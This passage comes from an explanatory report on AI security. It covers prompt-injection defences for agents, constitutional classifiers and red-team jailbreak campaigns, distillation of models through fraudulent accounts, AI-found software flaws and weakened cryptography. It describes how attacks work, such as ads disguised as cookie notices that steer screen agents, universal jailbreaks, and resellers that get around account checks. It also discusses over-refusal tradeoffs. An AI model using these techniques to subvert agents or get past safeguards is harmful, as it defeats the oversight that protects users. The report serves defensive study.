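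Better plans recover some of the loss. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner writes out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans are about four times as long as those for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan goes unused. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, and stronger planning models did better, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

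An attacker cannot add steps to such a plan but can still choose among the steps already in it. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it and land on the attacker's site. Policy checks help with email because they can restrict who receives a file, but they are of little use here because a click at a given point on the screen could do anything. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against this trick to be probabilistic, which means that repeated attempts again raise the attacker's chance of success.

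Other systems let the agent adapt but check each of its actions as it comes. Progent compares every tool call with a set of rules, and developers can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding it. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, tested it on a small open model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time with Progent and 25.8% without it. When the attacker tailored the message to Progent, the rate was 2.6%, though the researchers acknowledge that this low figure may owe as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Under attack, the agent with Progent completed 27% of its tasks instead of 45% and made about 15 times as many calls to the model.

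ROPE, a 2026 system, offers the best compromise so far. It accepts a sensitive detail, such as a payee's account number, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. Ma and colleagues ran it on Li and colleagues' 60 open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 26 of them, compared with 28 without any defence. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded at most 4.4% of the time in any of the three groups of tasks, while attacks on the undefended agent succeeded between 41% and 91% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE caused a larger drop in completed tasks, from 22 to 15. Several of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed ROPE, so an independent test with determined human attackers would be more convincing. But the result suggests that much of CaMeL's loss on open-ended tasks comes from its fixed plans, and that checking where data came from causes a much smaller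 loss.

### The price of access control

Old principles of access control solve the problem when the danger is a harmful action. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that stops the agent from sending Anna's tax return anywhere on a stranger's instructions, even if the model cannot tell the stranger's words from hers. Repeated attempts do not weaken the rule. Training and filtering are still useful because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the rule and offer some protection against false summaries, which the rule does not cover.

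The deployed products use cruder limits. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Atlas had a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user alert on sensitive sites. OpenAI also has the agent ask before it buys something or sends an email. Logged-out mode is the simplest form of least privilege. An agent without access to Anna's mailbox cannot leak its contents, but it also cannot answer her mail.

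Protecting weights takes money and inconveniences a developer's researchers, but its customers hardly notice. Locking down an agent, by contrast, means giving up some of the work the company wanted it to do, which is one reason many companies deploy exposed agents anyway. For routine jobs the loss is small, and an organisation could accept it today. The loss is largest when the agent's next step has to depend on text written by strangers. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure. Because of these tasks, the broad claim that existing techniques suffice for all of AI security is false, at least for now. OpenAI itself advises Atlas users to avoid prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

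## Attacks by customers: jailbreaks and copying a model from its answers

Software can keep a stranger from reading someone's tax return by checking who has permission to open the file. Such checks are much less useful when a customer misuses a model. The customer has paid for an account, logged in with the right password and typed a question into the prompt box, so every access check passes, as it should. The danger lies in what the customer asks for and plans to do with the answer, which access permissions don't cover.

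Customers can jailbreak a model to get forbidden help, for example with building a weapon, or distil it by training another model on its ordinary answers. Least privilege, which limits users to the access they need, offers little protection against either attack because customers need to ask questions and read the answers to use the model.

### Classifiers that read along

Developers first tried to stop jailbreaks by training the model itself to refuse. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, describe the result as an arms race. Attackers find a method and developers patch it, but similar methods keep working. One simple phrase overrode the built-in instructions of OpenAI's models for 22 months. The researchers conclude from the history of software flaws that defenders cannot stay ahead while new attacks cost far less than new defences, and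 that defenders usually have to invest heavily up front to change that.

Anthropic made an investment of this kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, surrounded the model that talks to the customer with separate models, called classifiers, that only judge whether a text is harmful. The method has four steps:

1. *Write the rules.* A "constitution" in plain English lists forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry.
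2. *Generate examples.* A model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds. Software then translates them, rephrases them and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content in disguise.
3. *Train two classifiers.* One reads the customer's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful.
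4. *Cut off the answer.* If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, even in the middle of a sentence.

The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one, since a classifier whose only chemistry examples were forbidden ones might learn to block all chemistry. The rules are also easy to change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes rewriting the rules in detail after a very broad first version blocked harmless biology questions.

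### What thousands of hours of attack found

Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject. They worried less about a single leaked answer, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them.

About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. At about the same level of detail as an unguarded model, the best participant got answers to six of the ten, counting all of that person's reports together. A programming error let participants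 read up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered, which is the only reason one report seemed to succeed completely.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that an attacker who gets a detailed answer six times out of ten is still unlikely to get every answer needed for a process with many steps. If a process has ten steps that each require a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call this an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who already knows half of the steps needs only five answers, and would get all five about 8% of the time.

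The classifiers stopped far more attacks than safety training did. On a sample of the participants' prompts, safety training alone lowered the attackers' success rate from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

The prototype had withstood determined human attackers, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which no customer would accept. Customers could accept a second version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of a set of machine-generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model on its own, but as of early 2025 it had not been tested against human attackers.

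Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that a classifier given only the answer missed some harmful answers. They replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to decide, using little compute, which exchanges needed it.

The solution is a probe, which multiplies numbers the guarded model computes internally while it writes by learned weights, then adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In one example it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Only exchanges that score above a threshold, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to the full classifier,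 and the system then gives the two scores nearly equal weight. The probe and classifier together catch more than two ordinary classifiers would, because their mistakes overlap less.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk flaws found | Attack attempts | Added computing (last generation = 100) | Real requests refused |
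|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 2025 version added about a quarter to the cost of running a model. If the last generation added about the same, the newest adds less than 1%. The newest refuses one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct.

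There is less evidence that the newest system is harder to jailbreak, because the comparison depends on a handful of flaws. Even if it were no better than the last generation, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, took 30 hours to find the one flaw, and never got useful answers to all eight questions. But paid testers had also found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, and outside experts with automated tools then found several.

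Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The company disclosed this in its August risk report and downgraded a judgement it had made in February. As in the TanStack attack on OpenAI, the developer had a working control but had not applied it everywhere.

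### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks new models with their developers' cooperation. Xander Davies, who leads this work, measures a model's defences by how long his team needs to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he compared two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break, using an attack that was already public, and the second took more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort.

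Davies attributes the gain to money and effort spent on particular defences, such as classifiers. More capable models were only slightly harder to break than less capable ones. Davies's explanation fits Ladish's view that companies can buy security. Encouragingly, developers did not have to wait for a better theory of how models work.

However, companies gained protection only where they had invested in it. The team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological weapons, but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The newest models from some companies took five hours to break, while those from others took 30 minutes. Safeguards improved much less on models whose weights the attacker holds. The team had broken every model it had tested.

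In spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The jailbreak took an hour less than the seven hours Davies had reported earlier, so by that measure safeguards had not improved, although the subjects may not have been equally well defended.

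Hours of expert work may also be becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a computer does the searching for jailbreaks, a defence that requires 40 times as much effort from the attacker may only increase the attacker's computing bill.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the best recent result in resisting jailbreaks. Anthropic says that its staff, the US government, the UK institute and private testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

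### What a higher price buys

Manufacturers rate some safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with good tools. Such a safe only has to hold until the guards arrive. Similarly, holding out for seven hours is an achievement if the developer notices the attack in that time. A real attacker may lose an account after too many blocked requests, which a paid tester doesn't have to worry about.

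Developers also look for misuse after the fact. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation right after it answers, stating what harm might be involved and how urgently a person should look. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

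If one in a thousand conversations is harmful, a 1% false alarm rate means that a million conversations produce about 10,000 false alarms and 780 correct ones, so reviewers have to depend on the urgency score. The test also could not count conversations that fooled both the model and the stronger classifier, and a jailbreak that has just fooled the model may well fool it again. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that others had missed.

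Unlike a burglar, who has to open every safe separately, attackers can copy a jailbreak, so the first spends the seven hours and the rest spend a minute. How quickly the developer learns of the jailbreak and blocks it therefore matters about as much as how long it took to find. Seven hours will deter a curious teenager but not a criminal gang or a state, for which it is one day of an employee's time.

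People disagree on what counts as a jailbreak. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put it under export controls because researchers at Amazon had got it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read Amazon's report, told Techzine (*Fix this code*) that no jailbreak had occurred.

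Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it. Anthropic notes that a security test and a break-in may involve the same actions and differ only in who is acting and with whose permission. A classifier that has only the conversation as input cannot verify either. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

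With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company is also drafting a severity scale from 0 to 4. It rates a jailbreak by how much attackers gain beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that got a model to reveal Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, before it became known in December 2021 would have scored well above 0. The same answer would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a better measure than hours because it depends on the harm an attacker could do. By this measure, a defence can succeed even if people keep finding jailbreaks, as long as the severe ones stay rare and short-lived.

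### How answers become a copy

To distil a model, a company sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. The student reads a prompt and the beginning of the answer and predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the token the original model chose more probable. That is, training minimises −Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | prompt, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁), where *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer and *p* is the probability the student gives each one. Developers train language models on ordinary text in the same way, except that here a stronger model wrote the text.

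The student model never receives the original weights, so it imitates the original rather than duplicating it. In 2024, RAND's experts were unsure how feasible this kind of copying was. By February 2026, companies were doing it commercially. Lawfare cites Anthropic's figures that Chinese developers had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also cites Google's report of an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini.

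Techniques that protect weights do not stop customers from copying a model from its answers. A hardware cap on outgoing data can hold back a 2-terabyte file for months, but a billion tokens of text take up only about 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth as much, and a public service has to send out text. Price is no obstacle either. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens cost $50,000.

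Answers that are useful to customers can also be used to train a rival model. For example, an explanation that helps a customer follow a proof is also a good training example for a student model. The seller could make the explanation worse, but that would also make it less useful to the customer. The seller therefore has to work out which customers are training a rival.

### Finding the copyists

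In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published advice on how to prevent companies from copying a model from its answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

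*Account checks* are meant to keep out customers from countries where the seller does not offer its service. The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that get around these checks. They also describe middlemen whose systems automatically obscure who is asking. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

Rate limits have a similar weakness. Anthropic's figures come to about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. Spread over three months, that would be about seven a day, which is less than many honest customers send. A limit low enough to stop these accounts would make the product useless to paying customers.

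Detection is more promising, because accounts that look ordinary individually may look odd as a group. The agencies advise sellers to look for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. They also want sellers, cloud platforms and resellers to share information, since attackers spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Banks share information about fraud in much the same way, but AI developers would be sharing information about customers with their closest competitors.

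The most doubtful suggestion from the NSA, CISA and FBI is that sellers should subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of copying the model, so that a model trained on those answers learns less. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without being told. The agencies say copiers already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers are less likely to run such tests.

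Fable 5 came with the newest defences, classifiers that were supposed to recognise distillation requests and pass them to an older model. The agencies report that Moonshot still extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train its model Kimi K3.

Developers can hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer without making the answer worse. Seeing the worked steps for a mathematical problem teaches a student much more about solving the next one than seeing only the solution. Developers therefore often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, though this also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its answer.

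Reasoning stays hidden only if every program that stores it or passes it on keeps it secret. In October 2026 the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction, the process that condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper, as Townsend reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026). Existing security techniques suit this part of the problem. Software engineers know how to keep a record secret and tie it to the system that made it, and they can repair such a flaw without making anyone's answers worse.

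### How much the copying explains

NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. The agencies accept distillation itself as a legitimate research technique.

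The volume of copying does not show how much the copied answers contributed to the Chinese companies' models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers, which only those companies could do. They also needed chips, engineers and a capable model to train.

There is also reason for some caution about the advisory's details. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, many months after R1 came out, so they may have helped with later versions but not with the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Distillation probably saved these companies a lot of time and money, but it is much less certain that they would have been far behind without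 it.

The answer affects how much inconvenience the defences are worth. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right that these models depend on a steady supply of answers, even imperfect defences could slow their progress considerably. If distillation is only one of several factors, the same defences would inconvenience honest customers for a much smaller gain.

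### Managing losses as a bank does

Banks have long faced this kind of problem. A thief with a stolen card number looks much like the card's owner, and a bank that declined every doubtful payment would soon lose its customers. So it scores each payment for fraud risk, declines the riskiest, reviews some of the rest afterwards and accepts some losses. AI developers now treat jailbreaks and distillation in much the same way, using classifiers, reviews and account closures.

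Suppose a request is harmful with probability *p*, answering a harmful request does damage *L*, and refusing an honest customer does damage *c*. Refusing is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, so the threshold for refusing is *p* = *c*/(*L* + *c*). If *L* is 1,000 times *c*, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If *L* is a million times *c*, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and the developer should refuse almost every question on a dangerous subject. Anthropic did something like this with biology when it launched Fable 5, then narrowed the filter as its classifiers improved.

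Distillation fits the comparison with fraud fairly well. The loss builds up over millions of exchanges, none of which matters much alone, and most of the immediate commercial damage falls on the seller, who can decide how much to spend on preventing it. But unlike a fraudulent payment, which a bank can sometimes reverse, what a student model has learned can't be taken back. The copied answers do become less valuable when the seller releases its next model.

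The comparison also works for jailbreaks that help with petty crime. It fails for the few that could help someone kill thousands of people, because a developer cannot average out an epidemic the way a bank averages its losses over a year. A 40-fold increase in the attacker's effort helps against these jailbreaks, but it does not justify offering the capability to everybody.

A developer can instead keep the most dangerous abilities out of the public product and sell them only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and is restricted to approved partners who defend computer systems. Access control becomes useful again because access depends on who the customer is. However, independent researchers who haven't been vetted can use only the public version, which refuses requests for those abilities.

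## AI-found software flaws: can patching and cryptography keep up?

Anthropic gives its strongest hacking models to vetted defenders, who use them to try to find flaws in ordinary software before criminals do. Nearly every defence against weight theft or an escaping agent runs on such software, so AI developers need those flaws fixed as much as anyone.

The usual practice of reporting a software flaw privately and giving the maker 90 days to fix it dates from a time when skilled attackers were scarce. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), this was safe as long as nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. The company no longer assumes this, because when one model can find a bug, other people's models can increasingly find it too. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at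 the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### Twice as many flaws

Known flaws get a number in a public catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 new entries in 2026 by 9 November. The total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Krebs on Security reported in October that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month alone, more than in any earlier full year.

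Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. But as the total number of flaws doubles, so does the number exploited, from under 700 to about 1,400. The true numbers may be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers may not exploit this autumn's flaws until next year.

### What became of Glasswing's findings

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations received access to Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own code, and by June they had more than 10,000 findings, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and publishes a ledger of the results. Outsiders can measure only this open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting to the ledger,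 according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

| Anthropic's open-source findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers had published a repair | 629 |
| Flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

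Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck considers the programme a disappointment. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites his count, in which Anthropic had reported 4,866 flaws besides the 217 marked fixed. Only 15 of the 217 were new since early September, although the models had added almost 12,000 findings in that time.

The 217 figure is probably too low. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have repaired, whether or not they answered the report, and Garrity has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick notes, and advertises its products at the end of the analysis. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight reported flaws.

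### The path of a patch

A flaw goes through six stages before its users are safe.

1. A model searches the code and proposes a candidate.
2. A person reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder reports it privately to the maintainers. From January 2027, Anthropic will give them 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw and 45 days for a lesser one. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days.
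4. The maintainers write and test a repair. Anthropic tries to send a suggested one with its report.
5. They release a new version. Attackers can compare it with the old one to work out what was wrong. Anthropic will wait 30 days after the release before it shares full technical details.
6. Everyone who runs the software installs the new version.

The first long backlog is in human review of what the models have found. Outside firms had reviewed 5,008 candidate flaws by 26 August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and 6,376 by 2 November, or about 20 a day. The models added about 215 a day between early September and November. At 20 a day, reviewers would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing new.

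In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings directly to projects that ask for them. This shifts the work of checking the findings to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, has published 34 reports from Anthropic. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and has yet to assess nine. It receives so many reports of low or medium severity that since 26 October it has accepted them only in public.

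Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. That figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms have checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as genuine, which may explain why it seems to contradict the results above. Careful checking seems to help. KIberblick attaches a reproducible demonstration to each report from its own small scanning project, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

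The other long delay is in installing patches. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to research by the rating agency Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. The attackers who broke into LastPass used a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. Some equipment, such as a water plant's control systems, is hard to update at all.

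Anthropic's shorter deadlines leave less time for others to find a flaw before it is repaired, but they don't speed up installation. Suppose maintainers use all the time they have, and a hospital then needs 90 days to install the repair. Under the old policy, the repair came out on day 90, Anthropic could publish the details on day 135, and the hospital was safe on day 180. Under the new policy, the repair for a serious flaw comes out on day 30, Anthropic can publish the details on day 60, and the hospital is safe on day 120. The hospital is vulnerable for two months less, but attackers can read the details for 60 days before it is safe, instead of 45. That trade is good only if other people's models will find the flaw anyway.

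A defender who controls both the code and the machines can avoid most of these delays. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Many of these may be trivial, but Anthropic didn't have to persuade volunteers to look at them.

### Who gains more?

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter on AI-enabled attacks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's hopeful claims that AI lets defenders repair weaknesses that have built up for years, and that they have a "defenders' window" in which to do it. Defenders can search their code for flaws before they release it, while attackers have to wait until it is out. If a flaw is repaired before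 release, nobody has to install a patch for it later.

Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaws. Many serious flaws let an attacker make a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these, but rewriting old programs by hand has been too expensive. If models can do the rewriting reliably, the case that defenders can keep up becomes much stronger.

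The same letter also includes reasons to think attackers may have the advantage. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the companies think organisations have only months to prepare, because AI is making sophisticated attacks cheap enough to use against hospitals and water treatment plants. Attackers still need only one missed flaw. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents found and used unknown flaws without a human hacker directing them, so a shortage of human skill no longer protects small targets. Many of the letter's signatories sell AI models or security products, so they benefit commercially from a sense of urgency.

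How much patching helps depends largely on whether attackers' models find the same flaws as defenders' models. Suppose an attacker's model finds 100 flaws in a program that the maintainers have already searched with their own model. Perhaps 90 of those flaws no longer work against an up-to-date copy if the two models find mostly the same flaws, but only 10 if they find mostly different ones. RAND's older figure, that the median zero-day stays hidden for five years, suggests that human hackers rarely find the same flaws, but models may do so much more often. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and Garrity thinks this is because other people found and fixed the flaws first.

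If attackers and defenders find mostly the same flaws, organisations that install patches quickly will benefit, but those that don't will be exposed to attacks on flaws that others have already fixed. The same AI models could then help defenders at a well-run cloud company and attackers targeting a hospital that is slow to patch.

Several measurements would show which side is ahead:

- the number of exploited flaws each month, rather than their share of a growing total;
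- the time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack, compared with the time users take to install the repair;
- the number of serious flaws that each new scan finds in code that models have already searched many times.

In May, Stenberg's team spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and was left with one minor flaw. The autumn reports have so far produced only minor ones too. This is weak evidence that serious flaws in carefully maintained code may be running out, at least those that current models can find. But curl has had far more scrutiny than most software, so a similar result for a hospital's patient database would mean much more.

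Garrity points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. At the usual rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six, but the difference is too small to prove much. The number should also be low if the programme worked, because finding flaws first is meant to stop attackers from using them.

### Proving that a flaw cannot exist

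Scanning can find flaws in a program but can't show that it has none. Formal verification can rule out any violation of a stated property. Programmers specify exactly what the program must do or never do, then prove mathematically that it complies for every possible input. A small checking program such as Lean verifies each step of the proof.

Proofs about software are long and tedious to write, so developers have mostly limited them to small, critical programs. AI models could make proofs practical for more software by writing them. The developer wouldn't need to trust the model, because a proof checker accepts only correct steps.

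People still have to get the specification right. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says that proofs in cryptography are also very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that checking the statement often takes a human expert.

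The method therefore suits some properties much better than others. "This program never writes outside its own memory" means the same for almost any program, so experts can state it once and models can then prove it for many programs. Proving that only authorised staff can read a file requires somebody to decide who is authorised. A proof also covers only the machine it describes, so it does not cover one that an attacker has altered, as in the TEE.fail attack, which attaches a circuit board to the memory.

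### When longer keys are enough

Repairing a program does not help if the mathematics behind its encryption fails. Encryption protects stored weights and the links between data centres, and digital signatures show that a chip is genuine. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secure connection, relies on mathematical problems that are believed, but not proved, to be hard. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement of 5 December that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

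RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In September 2026, AI coding agents helped break the public record for RSA challenge numbers twice in 16 days. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and did not need a new mathematical idea.

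The work that the best known method needs to factor a number *N* grows roughly as

exp[1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)].

By this formula, breaking an 896-bit key takes about seven times as much work as breaking an 829-bit one. Compared with 896 bits, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work, which is why Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organisations with a data centre full of graphics chips, and a 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much. Better software and more chips will not make up that difference soon, so anyone still using 1,024-bit keys can switch to longer ones.

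### When the mathematics gives way

The joint statement describes more serious weaknesses, which are in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies, working separately, found them while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which NIST, the US standards agency, chose to withstand future quantum computers.

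Outsiders have had to guess which systems are affected. On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect much of the internet's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. RSA and the larger curve P-384 might do as a stopgap. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites a *Financial Times* report that RSA is unaffected. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are at risk.

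Others are less sure what the advisory means. It tells operators to look for algorithms missing from the NSA's approved lists, but Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the agency usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so a missing one is not necessarily insecure. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) notes that no public paper explains what is wrong with the curves. Valsorda's reading is plausible, but so far only hints support it.

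If it is right, a longer key may not be enough, because attacks on a weakened kind of mathematics tend to improve. The remedy is to replace the scheme, and replacements already exist. ML-KEM is used for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

Days earlier, on 30 November, news of a separate Anthropic result had raised doubts about the replacements themselves. The result is a method that could let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems much faster than anyone had thought possible, if the lattices are large enough. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, finds no current threat to the standards. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way.

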